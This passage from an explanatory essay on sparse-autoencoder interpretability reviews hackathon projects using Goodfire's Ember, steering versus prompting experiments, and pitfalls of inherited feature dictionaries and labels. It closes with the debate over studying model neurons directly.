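A second team tried to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements) in Llama 3.1 8B's medical answers. Its write-up, Gradient Anatomy's *Hallucination Robustness in Medical Q&A* (2025), probably comes from the same hackathon. It thanks Apart and Goodfire but calls the event the "Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon".

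The team showed the model multiple-choice medical questions, each with a student's answer, and asked whether the student was right. They trained four kinds of classifier on Ember's feature activations to predict which questions would make the model hallucinate. All four were right about 60% of the time, which the team called insufficient. Guessing would score about 50%, because the model hallucinated on half of the training questions.

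Although a feature labelled "The model should not recommend technological or medical interventions" was one of the most useful for the classifier, steering with it only increased hallucinations. Steering with another feature, "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", at a strength of about 0.2 reduced the hallucination rate by 6% from a baseline of 26%, but other strengths raised the rate to as much as 75%. The team doesn't make clear whether the 6% means percentage points, which would bring the rate to 20%, or a relative fall, which would bring it to about 24%. Because this was the best of several settings, the result needs a test on fresh questions.

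The team also looked for features that activate almost only when the model doesn't know the answer. Earlier researchers had searched several layers of a smaller model and found such features for films and sports. The hackathon team found none for medicine. The closest candidates had sensible labels, such as "The assistant needs clarification or lacks sufficient information", but also activated on questions the model could answer. Ember gave access to only one layer, so the team couldn't check whether other layers had more selective features.

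Some projects used Ember without needing its features. Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, a page of hackathon work, describes one from March 2025 on bias in screening job applications. The team gave a model résumés that differed only in whether the name was male or female, and found a statistically significant preference for male names when the candidate's skills were an uncertain match. The analysis used logits, the scores a model outputs for possible next tokens, so any service that returns them would have been enough.

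### Auto Steer against a plain prompt

In January 2025, soon after Ember's launch, another researcher spent a week comparing Ember's automatic mode, Auto Steer, with simply asking the model for the same behaviour. *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports this comparison, which the tic-tac-toe project had left out.

For a request such as "be funny", the software generates text examples that do and don't show the behaviour, then searches the SAE's dictionary for features that distinguish the two sets. It optimises a strength for each feature and returns a short list of changes to apply during generation.

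The researcher chose 10 goals, including "be professional", "be creative" and "be technical", and tested each on 30 prompts. Twenty of the prompts covered general subjects. The other ten were specific to the goal, five that suited it and five that made it difficult. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B answered every prompt under five conditions:

- no instruction and no steering;
- the request added to the end of the prompt;
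- Auto Steer alone;
- an "agentic" method, in which Llama 3.3 70B chose three features, and their strengths, from the ten that best matched the request in a search;
- the added request and Auto Steer together.

This makes 3,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored each from 1 to 5 for coherence and from 1 to 5 for behaviour, where 3 meant no change from the baseline.

Plain prompting matched or beat both kinds of steering on most goals, and its answers stayed as coherent as the baseline. Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed behaviour less than a prompt did. Combining Auto Steer with a prompt gave the strongest behaviour, about 0.4 points higher, but with a similar loss in coherence. On the 70B model, the agentic method beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so Auto Steer's weakness probably came partly from how it chose features and strengths.

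The failures were easy to recognise. When asked for a story about a magical forest while Auto Steer pushed for creativity, the model wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas" and continued in that way. The features seem to have represented creativity as a topic better than they represented creative writing, much as a pirate feature might respond to news about piracy. The repetition also suggests that the steering was too strong. The researcher used the strengths Auto Steer returned, so the study is a fair test of the tool as Goodfire supplied it but doesn't show how well the same features would have worked at lower strengths.

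The researcher asks readers to treat the numbers as "directional signals". The goals were arbitrary, the scoring didn't fully match what the study meant to measure, and Goodfire updated its software after the experiments. If Auto Steer picks one set of features per goal, a bad pick spoils all 30 answers for that goal, so the results for ten goals are weaker evidence about the tool than 300 independent tests would be. Tone is also probably the easiest thing to control with a prompt. Steering might compare better on behaviour that a model won't adopt on request, or where a user is trying to override the instructions, but the study tested neither case.

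To avoid the loss of coherence, one reader suggested generating several answers without steering, reading the feature activations on each, and keeping the answer with the best pattern. This takes more computation but doesn't interfere with the model while it writes.

### How often a weekend project leads further

The tic-tac-toe project took about ten months to become a paper, and one of its four authors was at Apart. Few hackathon projects get that far. Apart Research reported in a November 2025 fundraising post that more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons had submitted 485 reports. Since December 2024, 45 participants had gone on to its Studio, a four-to-six-week programme for turning hackathon ideas into research proposals. Its Fellowship, which lasts four to six months, had taken 105 people and produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. Apart also reported 30 placements at more than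 20 organisations.

Fellows therefore amount to about 2% of participants, and placements to 0.6%. Even if every publication began as a hackathon report, fewer than one report in 20 would have led to a publication. These totals cover all of Apart's hackathons, most of which didn't involve Ember, so the rates for the Goodfire event could be quite different.

The percentages are low partly by design. Apart describes its programme as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit", and estimates that a hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, or $42 each, while supporting one fellow costs about $5,000. The percentages may also be too low because recent participants have had little time to publish or change jobs, and Apart has kept only limited records of people at local sites.

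It is harder to tell how much a hackathon affects someone's career. Apart's examples include Sami Jawhar, who joined the AI evaluator METR largely because of a hackathon project, and Prithvi Shahani, who used a portfolio of work to get a job at Anthropic. Apart chose these cases for a funding appeal, and it deliberately recruits people with experience in science and engineering, some of whom would have found such work anyway. The Ember projects are a selected group too, since abandoned projects are much harder to find than those that were written up. A better estimate would come from following everyone who signed up, including those who never submitted a report, and comparing them with similar people who didn't take part.

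## What can go wrong when the features are someone else's

The newcomers who used Ember inherited several of Goodfire's decisions along with its features. Goodfire had picked one layer per model, trained on chat logs, removed some of the features and had a language model label the rest. Neuronpedia's users inherit similar decisions from whoever trained each SAE. Any of these decisions can lead to a false result, though a researcher can usually test for it.

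### When a search finds nothing

A dictionary is only a partial list of what the model represents at one layer, so a researcher who searches it for "blackmail" and finds no feature can't conclude that the model has no concept of blackmail.

The concept may be clearer at another layer. Goodfire also suspects that models build some features across several layers. If so, an SAE at a single layer would capture only part of such a feature, and steering would change only that part. This might be why some of Ember's features had little effect.

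The training text also affects which concepts get features. McGrath and colleagues found a surprisingly broad range of concepts in the 70B dictionary, including clusters for biomedicine, physics and programming. But a dictionary has a limited number of features, and a concept that rarely comes up in chatbot conversations may not get one.

Goodfire also removed about 30% of the features from its 8B SAE and 3.5% from its 70B SAE. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath says the company targeted features for dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, which could easily include blackmail. The percentages include dead features, which never activate, so users lost less than the figures suggest, though Goodfire doesn't say how much less. Safety researchers, who have the best reasons to look for harmful features, had to email the company for access.

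To find out whether the model has the concept, the researcher can build a detector that doesn't use the dictionary. The simplest is the difference in means:

w = (average x over texts with the concept) − (average x over texts without it)

The score for a new text is x · w, averaged over its tokens. If this score separates new texts well and no feature does, the information is in the model but missing from the dictionary, though the model may not use it. About a hundred examples can be enough, but the method needs raw activations, so it suits a small model on a rented GPU.

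Even when the dictionary has the right feature, some of the concept may be in the reconstruction error, which steering does not change. If a researcher switches off a feature for French and the model still answers in French, the feature may look irrelevant. To check, the researcher can run the model on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, first with the feature on and then with it off. If the French disappears only in the second run, the feature does matter and the error term was making up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues cite early evidence that larger SAEs alone will not remove the error.

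### One concept in several features

SAE training penalises the total activation of the features. If a concept is present at strength 1, one feature at strength 1 incurs the same penalty as two identical features at 0.5 each, so the penalty does nothing to remove the duplicate. Goodfire calls these duplicates "echo" features, and they may be one reason why suppressing a behaviour in Ember often took several features. A researcher who sets one copy to zero removes only half of the concept, and might wrongly report that the feature has little to do with the behaviour.

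A researcher who has the SAE's weights can easily find duplicate features, because their directions have a cosine similarity close to 1. On a hosted service, the researcher can instead run several examples of the behaviour through the model, list every feature that responds, and suppress the whole group.

Absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, lowers the sparsity penalty. Let c be a direction for coffee and m a direction for whatever is particular to macchiato, both of length one and at right angles. The word "macchiato" produces c + m. Two separate features, each at strength 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along (c + m)/√2 rebuilds the same vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours the single feature, so the general coffee feature is inactive on "macchiato". A researcher using it to detect coffee would miss that word,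 and suppressing the feature would not stop the model from mentioning macchiatos.

Something like absorption may have happened in Llama 3.1 8B. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the model's 32 layers. Only five were active on "macchiato", though the way the model splits the word into tokens could also explain this. A researcher can test for absorption by trying many specific examples one at a time and, for each miss, checking which feature is active instead.

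Larger dictionaries also split concepts into more features. Ronge and colleagues recount that Anthropic found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in one of 4 million, and eleven in one of 34 million. Someone who steers with only one of the eleven may underestimate how well steering can control the whole concept.

When several features cover the same concept, their labels don't always help to choose among them. Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B has five coffee features, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and compared the features' activations on each list. The feature with the matching label came first on only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one expected by chance.

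Researchers who train their own SAE can choose the layer and the text and keep every feature, but the training incentives are the same. Some newer SAEs, including Google's Gemma Scope, are trained with a penalty on the number of active features rather than the sum of their activations. A pair of duplicates then incurs twice the penalty of a single feature, but absorption still lowers the penalty because it leaves one feature active instead of two.

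A private dictionary also makes results harder to compare. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Two newcomers with their own SAEs might therefore have no features in common. With Neuronpedia, anyone can open feature 9463 at layer 18 and repeat the coffee tests.

### Labels that fit the examples but not the feature

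Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate two of Anthropic's claims, that SAE features are interpretable and that they can be used to steer a model. They used open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and reproduced the basic results. Feature 9463, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the closer a sentence was to the topic of coffee. Steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

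Other labels were wrong in ways that their wording did not reveal:

- A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket".
- A feature for Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", ignored the word "coffee" on its own but was active on "cup of poison".
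- A feature for discussions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

The density figure on the dashboard immediately shows the problem with the climate feature. The others need the sentence test described earlier, with lookalike words such as "coffin" among the negative examples. Steering at several strengths is also important, because a single strength can make a good label look bad. When Ronge and colleagues steered with a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and became tennis only at strength 2.

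The researchers chose these examples by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their study therefore shows that such errors are easy to find, but not what share of labels is wrong.

Label scores, which measure how well a label predicts a feature's activations, are less reassuring than they look. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random-weight versions of them, which can't have learned anything about the world. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. To score a label, they marked certain tokens in texts and asked Llama whether the marks matched the feature.

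In the larger models, random weights scored close to trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every token's input with fresh noise. Features from a network with random weights can score well because the network still responds differently to different words. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. A label for one word is easy to write and scores well, but the feature doesn't reflect any concept the model learned.

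Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They measured how widely each feature's activation was distributed over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract, while in random models it stayed low. A newcomer can calculate it from the examples on a feature's dashboard. A low value is fine for a study of one word, but it is a warning sign for a feature that supposedly represents honesty.

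### Detecting a concept and steering with it

An SAE that works well for steering may be poor for classification. McGrath and colleagues found that steering benefits from narrower and sparser SAEs (fewer features in total and fewer active at once) near the middle of the model. They expect classification to benefit from wider SAEs at early or late layers, depending on the task. This makes sense because each feature in a narrow SAE covers more of a concept, so steering with one feature has a larger effect. A classifier can combine dozens of small features, and it loses weak signals when the SAE sets them to zero. A poor classifier built on Ember's features is therefore weak evidence about what information Llama represents.

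*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the two uses. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models, taken from Neuronpedia's labels, with 144 generated training examples per concept. The detection test includes words used in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words. Detection scores are AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

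For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
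| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAE's poor detection score comes from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is still only about as good as counting words.

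An answer scores at least 1 overall if none of its three ratings is zero, so an average steering score of 0.165 means that at most one SAE-steered answer in six was acceptable on all three. Using the examples to choose features didn't help, so a feature that detects a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is a partial rebuttal. They relabelled Gemma Scope features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post that activated it and checked how well this predicted the post's tags. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

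The rebuttal shows that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested, but these were the best matches rather than typical features. The LoRA score also came from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA might have scored higher on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can confirm what a feature does. They also found that sparsity made little difference to steering, contrary to Goodfire's experience.

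Their method is also useful to newcomers because it needs little compute. The SAEs have open weights, so Jørgensen and Hansen could replace the labels without training a new dictionary, and for most of the sites the whole experiment took less than a day on one data-centre GPU. A researcher who distrusts an inherited label can do the same on a smaller scale with a few dozen texts.

### Neurons or SAE features

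Some researchers now think SAEs are unnecessary because a model's own neurons are clear enough to study directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition, and that neurons mostly grow from one meaning into related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The estimate is preliminary and depends on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job.

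In the paper that followed in November, Tigges and colleagues tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. The description "coffee" would pass even if the neuron also fired on "coffin".

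Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. Wu and Arora are also the first two names on AxBench.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when it fires for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it fires for a Gospel writer. Its automated label doesn't mention John, which is what connects these seemingly unrelated cases.

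*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far Goodfire's results generalise. It repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token, so explaining a whole answer remains hard even if each neuron is clear.

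testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and wants to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unusual inputs like these, where descriptions based on ordinary text are most likely to fail.

Both sides may be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, neurons could be readable on their own, while the residual stream, which Ember's SAEs read, would still need something like an SAE. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort from breaking models into components to safety work with nearer-term uses.

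A newcomer doesn't have to settle the dispute before running a study. Neuronpedia hosts neurons as well as SAE features, and using neurons avoids several of the inherited choices. Neurons are part of the model, so nobody had to choose training text for them, and they have no reconstruction error. Their labels can still be wrong, as the "John" neuron shows, so the labels need the same tests, plus a check of which output tokens the neurons promote.

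Researchers can also steer with neurons. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and a researcher can copy that vector from the model's open weights and give it to Neuronpedia as a custom vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods. It also found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

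In the pirate study, the student could therefore steer with an SAE feature, a neuron and a difference-in-means vector on the same prompts, each at its own best strength. If all three produce pirate speech and the same factual errors, the errors probably don't come from a quirk of the SAE. If only the SAE feature causes errors, the student should suspect the feature before drawing conclusions about the model.
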